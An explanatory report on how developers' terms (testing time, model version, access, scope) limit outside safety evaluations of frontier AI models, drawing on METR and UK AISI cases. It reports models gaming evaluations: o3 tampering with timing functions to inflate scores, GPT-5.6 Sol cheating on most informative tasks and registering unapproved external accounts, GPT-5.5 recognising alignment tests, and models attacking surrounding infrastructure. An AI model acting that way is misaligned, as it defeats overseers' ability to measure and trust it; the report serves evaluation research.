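# Time, model version, access and scope in AI evaluations commissioned by developers

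## What a commissioned evaluation is and which terms the developer sets

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving the people who supervise the model. They do most of this testing themselves, but since 2023 some developers have also invited outside organisations to run their own tests. In a commissioned evaluation, an outside organisation tests a model at the developer's invitation and on agreed terms, whether or not it is paid. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that one reason to use outside testers is to keep the company from merely confirming its own views. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal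 safety work but do not replace it.

The developer usually decides how long the testers have, which version of the model they test, what access and tools they get, and which risks they look at. Any of these terms can keep testers from finding something that is there. This matters most for a clean result, meaning a report that the tests found no sign of the danger the testers were looking for, because the terms may partly explain that result.

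### Where the practice began

One of the first organisations to do this work was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. In March 2023, when it was a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, it reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It became a separate organisation later that year.

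*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and rejects the label of auditor that some people had given METR. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release decision. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

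In GPT-4's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks, OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require the testers to examine the final version and do their own fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they chose. The testers had worked with several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them. They never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better.

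Developers have since given evaluators much more. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, a problem that better contract terms would not fix.

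### From invitation to system card

One example is METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. METR agreed to assess, without payment, the model's ability to speed up AI research (AI R&D). In its summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) reports that Anthropic then provided access for 10 business days through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

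Evaluators also operate differently when they work on an unreleased model. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, what the timetable is and what the model can do, and they refer to the model by a codename.

METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It ran five tasks on Opus 5.5. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, which went into the system card.

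Many readers will see a much shorter account of the evaluation. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers and adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as having tested the model before release. Readers have to go to METR's own text to learn the evaluation's limits. METR calls the evaluation preliminary, did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct match what people intend.

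The developer's review can result in few or many redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Two weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed.

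OpenAI's communications and legal staff likewise had to approve METR's summary of its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) explains that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

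### Time, version, access and scope

The testing window is the period in which the evaluator can use the model before findings are due. For Opus 5.5 it was 10 business days. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also describe windows of more than 20 business days.

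The usable window is the part of the testing window after the right version works on the evaluator's systems and before the draft report is due. If an evaluator has ten days, but the connection only works from the start of day three and the developer wants a draft by the end of day eight, the usable window is six days.

Version matters because a model can keep changing while outsiders test it. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in training, and the final checkpoint is the one the developer intends to release. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. A developer can also supply a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer any request, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Biology experts working with OpenAI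 used one to test their own scenarios.

Access covers everything the developer gives the evaluator, including versions of the model, its reasoning, its internals and information about it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a second version that METR calls "railfree", a setup guide, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Evaluators want the chain of thought partly to check for sandbagging, which means a model deliberately underperforming on a test.

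OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model's chain of thought revealed a caveat that its answers alone could not. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, so its answers showed no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But Apollo also read the reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test. It found none in comparison samples without the threat.

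A model's affordances, meaning the tools, budgets and permissions it can act with, also affect what it can do in a test. One affordance is internet access, which UK AISI turned on for a hacking exercise in July 2026 so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI reports in a post on cyber evaluations by outside testers (OpenAI, 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol then registered accounts with real outside providers, which UK AISI had not approved. UK AISI made the choice about internet access, but OpenAI has since said that it will review how it assesses such requests.

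A model that works through many steps also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and keep going. On OpenAI's own hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better with a scaffold that condensed earlier work during long runs while preserving the relevant parts. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, scaffolds, budgets or further training. In another example from OpenAI, UK AISI raised the budget for a set of hacking tasks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), and performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the better score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

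Scope means the risks, behaviours and systems that an evaluation covers. The Opus 5.5 agreement covered AI R&D. But the developer does not always set the scope. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR focused more on capability than on alignment, explaining that it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

METR also had problems with the tests in that evaluation. It tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither figure and relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

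Evidence of this sort can amount to developer assurance, a statement by the developer that the evaluator relies on but cannot check. For example, METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, since such training could lead a model to conceal its intentions. An evaluator who can only send requests to the finished model cannot confirm how the developer trained it.

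### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI divides its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. They leave the outsider in quite different positions.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about the model. Such teams evaluated GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. METR measured how long a task the model could complete, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio contributed a test of practical virology knowledge.

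A methodology review examines the developer's experiments instead of repeating them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The company judged that few outside organisations had the infrastructure to do the same. Over several weeks, it shared its results and details of its method with reviewers, who recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment this way, but they depend on the developer to run an improved version.

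Expert probing draws on professional judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The company used their answers as one input to its own assessment.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR and SecureBio are nonprofits. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a firm specialising in security testing. Governments have their own institutes, which can call on expertise that private evaluators may struggle to get. According to NIST, the US standards agency, when the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, specialists from the National Security Agency helped with the hacking tests and others from the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology tests.

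OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on the results, though some decline it. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Donations fund METR, but it refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, so it can afford to decline payment. But METR does use large amounts of free tokens from developers. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, so it may consider METR compensated for evaluations that METR calls unpaid.

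Other evaluators have different rules about accepting money. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the nonprofit to take paid evaluations if it discloses them, though Transluce reports having done none so far. It does accept donations from developers' staff. Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6%.

The largest sums are for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer's systems for months with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company argues that pooled or government money would be better. A month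 later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough that the fees may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but the two companies have close business ties, since Accenture is also a major customer for Anthropic's coding tool.

### Why access matters more than the fee

Refusing a fee gives an evaluator little extra say over the terms, because only the developer can provide access to a model before release. METR can test some models without an invitation, and it chose its own timetable and scope when it tested several from the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. But it had to wait until those models were public, when its findings could no longer affect the decision to release them.

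Outside rules so far specify little about the terms. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not say what that means in practice. They also give reasons why a developer with nothing to hide might set restrictive terms. Detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets such as a model's size, outside testers take up staff time, and a long testing period can delay a release.

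The developer also controls who gets access to its next model. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who worries that a less than glowing report will mean no further invitations. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot address this pressure, even though it has rules on conflicts of interest. The scenario is hypothetical, and METR's record offers some evidence against the worry. METR reports that its conclusions were not changed by OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol summary or by Anthropic's review of the risk report assessment. But that evidence covers only the review of a finished draft. An evaluator anxious about the next invitation could yield to the developer much earlier, when agreeing what to test or deciding how hard to push for more time.

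## Setting the length of the testing window

An evaluator who asks for more time has to explain what the extra days are for. Before running the tests, the evaluator must connect to the model, get its own software working with it and find out how to make it perform well. Afterwards, people have to check what the model did and write up the findings before the developer's deadline.

### What takes up the time

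Besides a password, an evaluator connecting to an unreleased model needs to know that the connection can handle many requests and that the evaluator's software can read the answers. METR had a small problem of this kind with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR could not request several alternative answers at once through the interface, so its scaffold used more tokens for every step. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used in any evaluation.

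The test software often needs repair too. A tool's instructions may suit an older model better than the new one, or a task may require software that the model doesn't have. Faults like these cause what evaluators call spurious failures, which make the model look less able than it is. When METR read failed runs by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

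Even with working software, a model may need different prompts or a better way of planning before it shows what it can do. This elicitation mattered when METR tested o1-preview, one of the first OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. At first, o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o. After four days of work on the scaffold, it matched the best public model METR had evaluated. Without time for those changes, METR would have reported that o1-preview was weaker than GPT-4o.

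Those four days did not show where the improvement would stop. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities, partly because many of the remaining failures looked fixable. But o1-preview was a new kind of model, so METR's existing scaffold probably suited it poorly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was closer to models METR had already tested, and METR's usual scaffold seemed to work better with it than the one OpenAI had built for Codex. The time needed for elicitation probably depends a lot on how much the new model differs from the last one.

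The main test runs come next. METR's time horizon estimate is based on 170 tasks, some of which would take a skilled person many hours. The tasks can run overnight and in parallel, so extra computing power can shorten this stage more easily than the others.

People then have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each attempt, because some apparent successes turn out to be cheating. METR used another AI model to search 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for signs of cheating. The search flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

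Reading transcripts moved the estimate by roughly an hour for cheating and by three quarters of an hour in the opposite direction for faulty tasks. Neither correction changed METR's conclusion, because its uncertainty range was already 75 minutes to almost 6 hours and even the top of that range looked safe. Corrections of that size could change the conclusion for a model close to a danger threshold.

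Drafting comes last. It can be quick, but its deadline is usually the firmest because the developer wants time to review the text before launch.

### A ten-day budget cut to five

Suppose an evaluator has ten working days and an existing set of tasks. The illustrative figures below show how the work might fit into that time and what would happen if the developer offered half as much.

| Work | Ten-day window | Five-day window |
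|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the model | 1 day | 1 day |
| Repairing the scaffold | 2 days | 1 day |
| Elicitation | 2 days | ½ day |
| Test runs | 2 days | 1½ days |
| Reading transcripts | 2 days | ½ day |
| Drafting | 1 day | ½ day |

Connecting takes as long as before, and the evaluator still has to run the tests and write something. Most of the reduction therefore comes from elicitation and reading, which fall from four days to one. These stages are the easiest to cut because the evaluator can report a score even after doing very little of either.

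That score may look just as precise as one from the longer window, but with less elicitation it is more likely to understate what the model can do. Less reading can lead to errors in either direction, since faulty tasks lower the score and undetected cheating raises it. When a result is clean, the main concern is errors that lower the score, because they can hide a dangerous ability.

Preparing before the testing window opens helps an evaluator more than having a bigger team. Extra staff can't read the transcripts of runs that haven't finished, and it makes little sense to start the main runs while colleagues are still changing the scaffold. The evaluator can build its tasks, try its scaffold on the developer's previous model and send its questions in advance. Answers can take days to arrive. METR sent OpenAI a checklist about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the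 most critical parts five days later.

### Calendar days, working days and usable days

METR published a dated record of that evaluation, so readers can compare the length of the window with the time METR could use. METR says the evaluation took two weeks. It first got access on Tuesday 4 November and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on Friday 14 November. That is 11 calendar days, counting both dates, or nine working days.

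The usable window was much shorter. The version that OpenAI later named as final arrived on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug may have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected the results in its report after this warning, except where the report refers to an earlier checkpoint. METR had at most three working days from the warning to sending the preliminary report, counting both of those days.

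METR may have kept testing after that, since it did not publish until 19 November. It had also used the earlier days, for instance to look for broken tasks with the early checkpoint. But some checks remained incomplete. METR looked at the model's visible reasoning in 81 transcripts and said it hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations. It also could not compare different scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, which it attributed to infrastructure. More days might have helped with both, though METR does not say so.

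Readers of a report should check what a stated number of days refers to. "Two weeks" can mean 14 days of access or 10 working days. It can also include days the evaluator spent waiting for a working version, or days after it had sent its findings.

### How long evaluators have had

Some developers and evaluators publish the length of their testing windows. In the table below, "via miclchen" marks figures from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research for that compilation, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The compilation quotes the original documents, but anyone relying on one of those rows should check the original first.

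| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed window | Working days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access from a week before release | About 5 | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in a single week | About 5 | METR, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | 10 to 15 | OpenAI |
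| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | About 15 | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic, via miclchen |
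| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |

METR seems to have had more time since spring 2025 than before, while the UK institute's windows stayed at about a week or less. With so few figures, this difference could easily be chance. The shortest window was the UK institute's three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, also short of time, declined to give a formal assessment of that model.

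The rows do not all measure the same thing. The week for GPT-4.5 runs from first access to the model's release, and METR presumably needed to finish before the release. The dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max run from first access to the preliminary report. The week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is how long METR spent on most of the work, and METR may have had access for longer.

Evaluators and developers often don't publish the length of the testing window. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR carried out with developers between March 2023 and September 2026 but gives a window for only seven. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and documents that OpenAI provided but not the number of days. METR is one of the more open evaluators, so others probably omit the window more often. The only window miclchen found for Google was in 2024, when outside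 testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

Testing windows of a week or less have been common among the published cases in the table, but the table can't establish what is typical, because the unpublished windows could be longer or shorter. Short windows may go unpublished because a developer may not want to advertise a rushed test. Long ones may also go unreported, since evaluators often mention time when they explain the limits of their work, and a team that had plenty of it has less reason to bring it up.

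### The dispute over o3

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days, a report Chivers (2025) summarised for Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. People involved told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. They thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

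City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. One of them called the shorter testing "reckless" and thought the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

METR had longer than that. OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR wrote in its own report, as miclchen quotes it, that the work took place "over only three weeks". The system card does not specify whether the 15 days were working days or calendar days. If they were working days, the two figures agree, since three working weeks contain 15 of them. If they were calendar days, METR may have analysed its results for another week after its testing ended.

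METR warned in its report that the testing time was short and that it had tested the models only with simple scaffolds. What happened with o1-preview gives some reason to take the caveat about scaffolds seriously. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, already above its projection from earlier models, and the estimate might have been higher with a better scaffold.

METR still caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, which asked it to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the functions that measured time. An evaluator can find frequent misbehaviour like this in two or three weeks. Rarer behaviour, or behaviour that appears only with a better scaffold, would be easier to miss.

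The Decoder reports that OpenAI defended its approach by citing efficiency gains from automated tests, and that Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had criticised testing checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions.

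Automation can shorten some of the work, since a computer can run a fixed set of tasks much faster than people can, and an AI model can search the transcripts for problems. But METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that people still need to read transcripts, because about half of the runs that its automated search flagged were false alarms. Automated tests, at least in 2025, probably also couldn't have replaced the four days that METR's staff spent on o1-preview's scaffold.

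The newspaper's comparison is weak because six months is the length of the whole testing effort for GPT-4, while "days" seems to describe the time some individual testers had with o3. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but did not say how long each of them could use the model. The time per tester may therefore have fallen less than the newspaper implies. Even so, METR had GPT-4.5 for only a week in February 2025, so the claim that some testers had only days with o3 is easy to believe.

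### What decides the length

The start of the window usually depends on when a suitable version of the model is ready, and the end depends on the launch date. If training runs late and the developer keeps its launch date, the evaluator has less time to test. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI did not tell METR which checkpoint was final until 11 November, eight days before METR published its report. To offer ten working days with a confirmed final version, OpenAI would have had to settle on one sooner or launch later.

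Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests a tight schedule. As quoted by miclchen, Anthropic acknowledged that outside testers had "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround". The UK institute received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model.

A longer window also leaves more time for details of an unreleased model to leak. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and suggest safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator does. But someone at the company has to set these up and monitor them, and the employees who know how may be busy with the launch. A standard set of terms would save some time on negotiation, and a single contact at the developer would also save time by fixing problems quickly.

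A longer window also takes more of the evaluator's staff time. Developers now release models often, and a nonprofit that spends a month on one model has fewer staff for the next. The extra time is useful only if the evaluator has staff available to use it.

Governments can also shape the window, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which therefore had no pre-release testing window. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

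That same month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had checked them. On 12 October, the UK government announced that its institute would keep its early access after all (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he avoided promising that the arrangement would last. If a developer lets one government finish before another starts and does not move its launch date, the second gets only the time that remains.

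### When a short window is enough

Developers have a reasonable case for short windows when a model is only a small step beyond the last one. The evaluator already has suitable tasks and a working scaffold, and can concentrate on checking for large changes. METR took this approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to bring serious risks from automated AI research or from models surviving on their own outside human control, so it needed to find out whether the new model was a modest improvement.

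The results suggested that it was. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so allowing more tokens would probably not have changed the conclusion. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two long programming projects, as GPT-5 had.

But this approach only works if the evaluator can tell that the step is small. To judge this, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements that the model's abilities were in line with the growth in computing power used for training, and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. A shorter window leaves less time to look for evidence against such assurances, so the evaluator's conclusion depends on them more.

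Extra time also helps little when the tests no longer work. METR could not get a trustworthy estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Another week with the same tasks would probably not have narrowed the range much. METR needed harder tasks that were also harder to cheat on, and building those can take longer than any testing window a developer is likely to offer.

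Developers may also invite fewer outside evaluators if every invitation means a long delay. Most of this testing is voluntary, so an evaluator has good reason to accept a short window, since a week is better than no access. That reason doesn't make the results more reliable, and the evaluator should still report how much time it had.

### The benchmark of 20 business days

Two documents give a figure for how long an evaluation should take. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is vague about access in general, but it states that at least 20 business days is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as quoted by miclchen.

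AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, uses the same number more cautiously, saying that at least 20 business days are often necessary to assess "substantially novel systems". This fits METR's experience, since o1-preview needed much more work on its scaffold than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to have. The qualification also lets a developer argue that its latest model isn't novel enough to need the full period.

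None of the windows in the table reaches 20 business days. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and the UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6. METR's window for GPT-5 comes closest. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. But METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, its 17th business day, and it is unclear from the published record whether it could keep using the model until release.

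The US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so at its longest this period is about the same as the European one. But 30 days is a maximum, while the Code and AEF-1 describe a minimum. A developer could give the government access five days before release and still be within the American period. The order also concerns the government's own access and does not guarantee time for a nonprofit such as METR.

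None of these figures comes with a rule for when the count starts. If the 20 days begin with the first login, a late checkpoint or a faulty connection can use up much of that time. An evaluator can avoid this by agreeing with the developer that the count starts once the final checkpoint works on the evaluator's systems, and that any days lost because the developer replaces or repairs that version are added back. The agreement should also give the date the first draft is due, because the evaluator's usable time ends then.

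Such terms can disrupt a developer's launch plans. If METR had been entitled to ten fresh working days after the bug warning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 12 November, its draft would have been due on 25 November, six days after it published its report. OpenAI would have had to delay the launch or release the model before it had METR's findings.

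## Choosing which version of the model is tested

An evaluator can gain time by starting with an early checkpoint, while the developer is still training the model. The released model may then differ from the one the evaluator tested. How much this matters depends on what the developer changes between that checkpoint and the release.

### What can change before release

Most changes to the model itself come from post-training. In this stage, the developer further trains a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, so that it can follow instructions, reason and use tools. Even a small improvement between two checkpoints can matter in a long test, because a model that formats its commands incorrectly may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

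Safety training happens at the same stage. It teaches the model to refuse certain requests, so a checkpoint from before this training may help with a dangerous task that the released model would decline. Evaluators may prefer such a checkpoint or a helpful-only version when measuring raw ability, but to check whether the refusals hold up, they need the model that users will get.

The developer also adds a system prompt with standing instructions, tools for searching the web or running code, and safeguards such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), which can stop the model from completing a harmful task. Testers don't always want these additions either. OpenAI notes that some outside hacking tests are run with safeguards deliberately lowered to measure underlying ability, so the model behaves differently from the public product.

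These additions can greatly change how a model behaves. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Readers of an evaluation therefore need to know these settings as well as the checkpoint.

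Developers keep changing models after release. The final checkpoint is only the version at launch, and the developer may replace it within weeks. UK AISI suggests testing again after significant changes, such as new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

### What an early version is good for

Early access helps most with the evaluator's own tests. For example, METR found seven faulty tasks while working with an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR left them out, its time horizon estimates for both the new model and the older GPT-5 rose by about 28%. The faults were in the tasks, so METR would have had to deal with them whichever version OpenAI released.

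Scores carry over less reliably between versions, since they depend on the model. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time, unless the developer gives up late improvements or delays the launch. Evaluators may instead get a series of versions and have to decide how much work to put into each before they know which one the developer will release.

### METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, day by day

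METR was in this position in November 2025. The last column below gives the number of working days from the date in that row to the day METR sent OpenAI its draft, counting both days.

| Date | Event | Working days left |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 November | METR gets an early checkpoint | 9 |
| Wednesday 5 November | METR gets a connection that shows this checkpoint's reasoning, and sends OpenAI its questions | 8 |
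| Friday 7 November | METR gets a second checkpoint, also with visible reasoning | 6 |
| Monday 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions | 5 |
| Tuesday 11 November | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is final | 4 |
| Wednesday 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests | 3 |
| Friday 14 November | METR sends its draft | 1 |

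For the first three working days, METR had only a version that OpenAI later replaced. It then had the final checkpoint for two working days before OpenAI confirmed that it was final. During those two days, METR could either lose time by waiting or risk wasting its full runs on a version that OpenAI might replace again. The bug warning came a day after the confirmation and put the earlier results in doubt anyway.

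METR therefore had at most three usable working days, or closer to two if the warning came late in the day. That is no more than 30% of the ten working days in its stated two weeks. METR had to fit its 385 runs on longer tasks into that time or into the few days between the draft and publication.

METR's report still included some evidence from the early checkpoint. Of the five failed attempts at each of the two long programming projects, three came from the early version and two from the later one. A model that could complete such a project half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, but five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Five failures are therefore much stronger evidence than two, provided the versions were about equally capable. METR states how many attempts came from each version, so readers can decide whether to count them all.

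### The mismatch over o1

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. After METR adapted its scaffold, the checkpoint performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. But according to OpenAI (2024), METR thought about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. METR also did not know which tool formats the model had learned in training.

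The US and UK government institutes had similar trouble when they tested o1 together. The version they received had problems calling tools and formatting its output, and it lacked some of the safety measures that OpenAI planned for the release. The institutes changed their prompts and gave the model simple ways to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests, and wrote, "This report makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1." They also told readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was safe or appropriate for release.

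The disclaimer makes some of the scores hard to use. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 completed 50% of the UK institute's software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the best older model. Part of that gap may come from faults that OpenAI fixed before release.

It is also unclear which version the institutes had. Their technical report gives a dated identifier for each of the four older models but none for o1. In one place, it describes the model as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. OpenAI may not have given the institutes an identifier they could publish.

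OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) was also vague at first, warning only that figures for the model in production might "vary slightly". In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that the data did not reflect the released model. Yet even thezvi wrongly presumed that METR had tested the final o1, when it had tested an earlier checkpoint.

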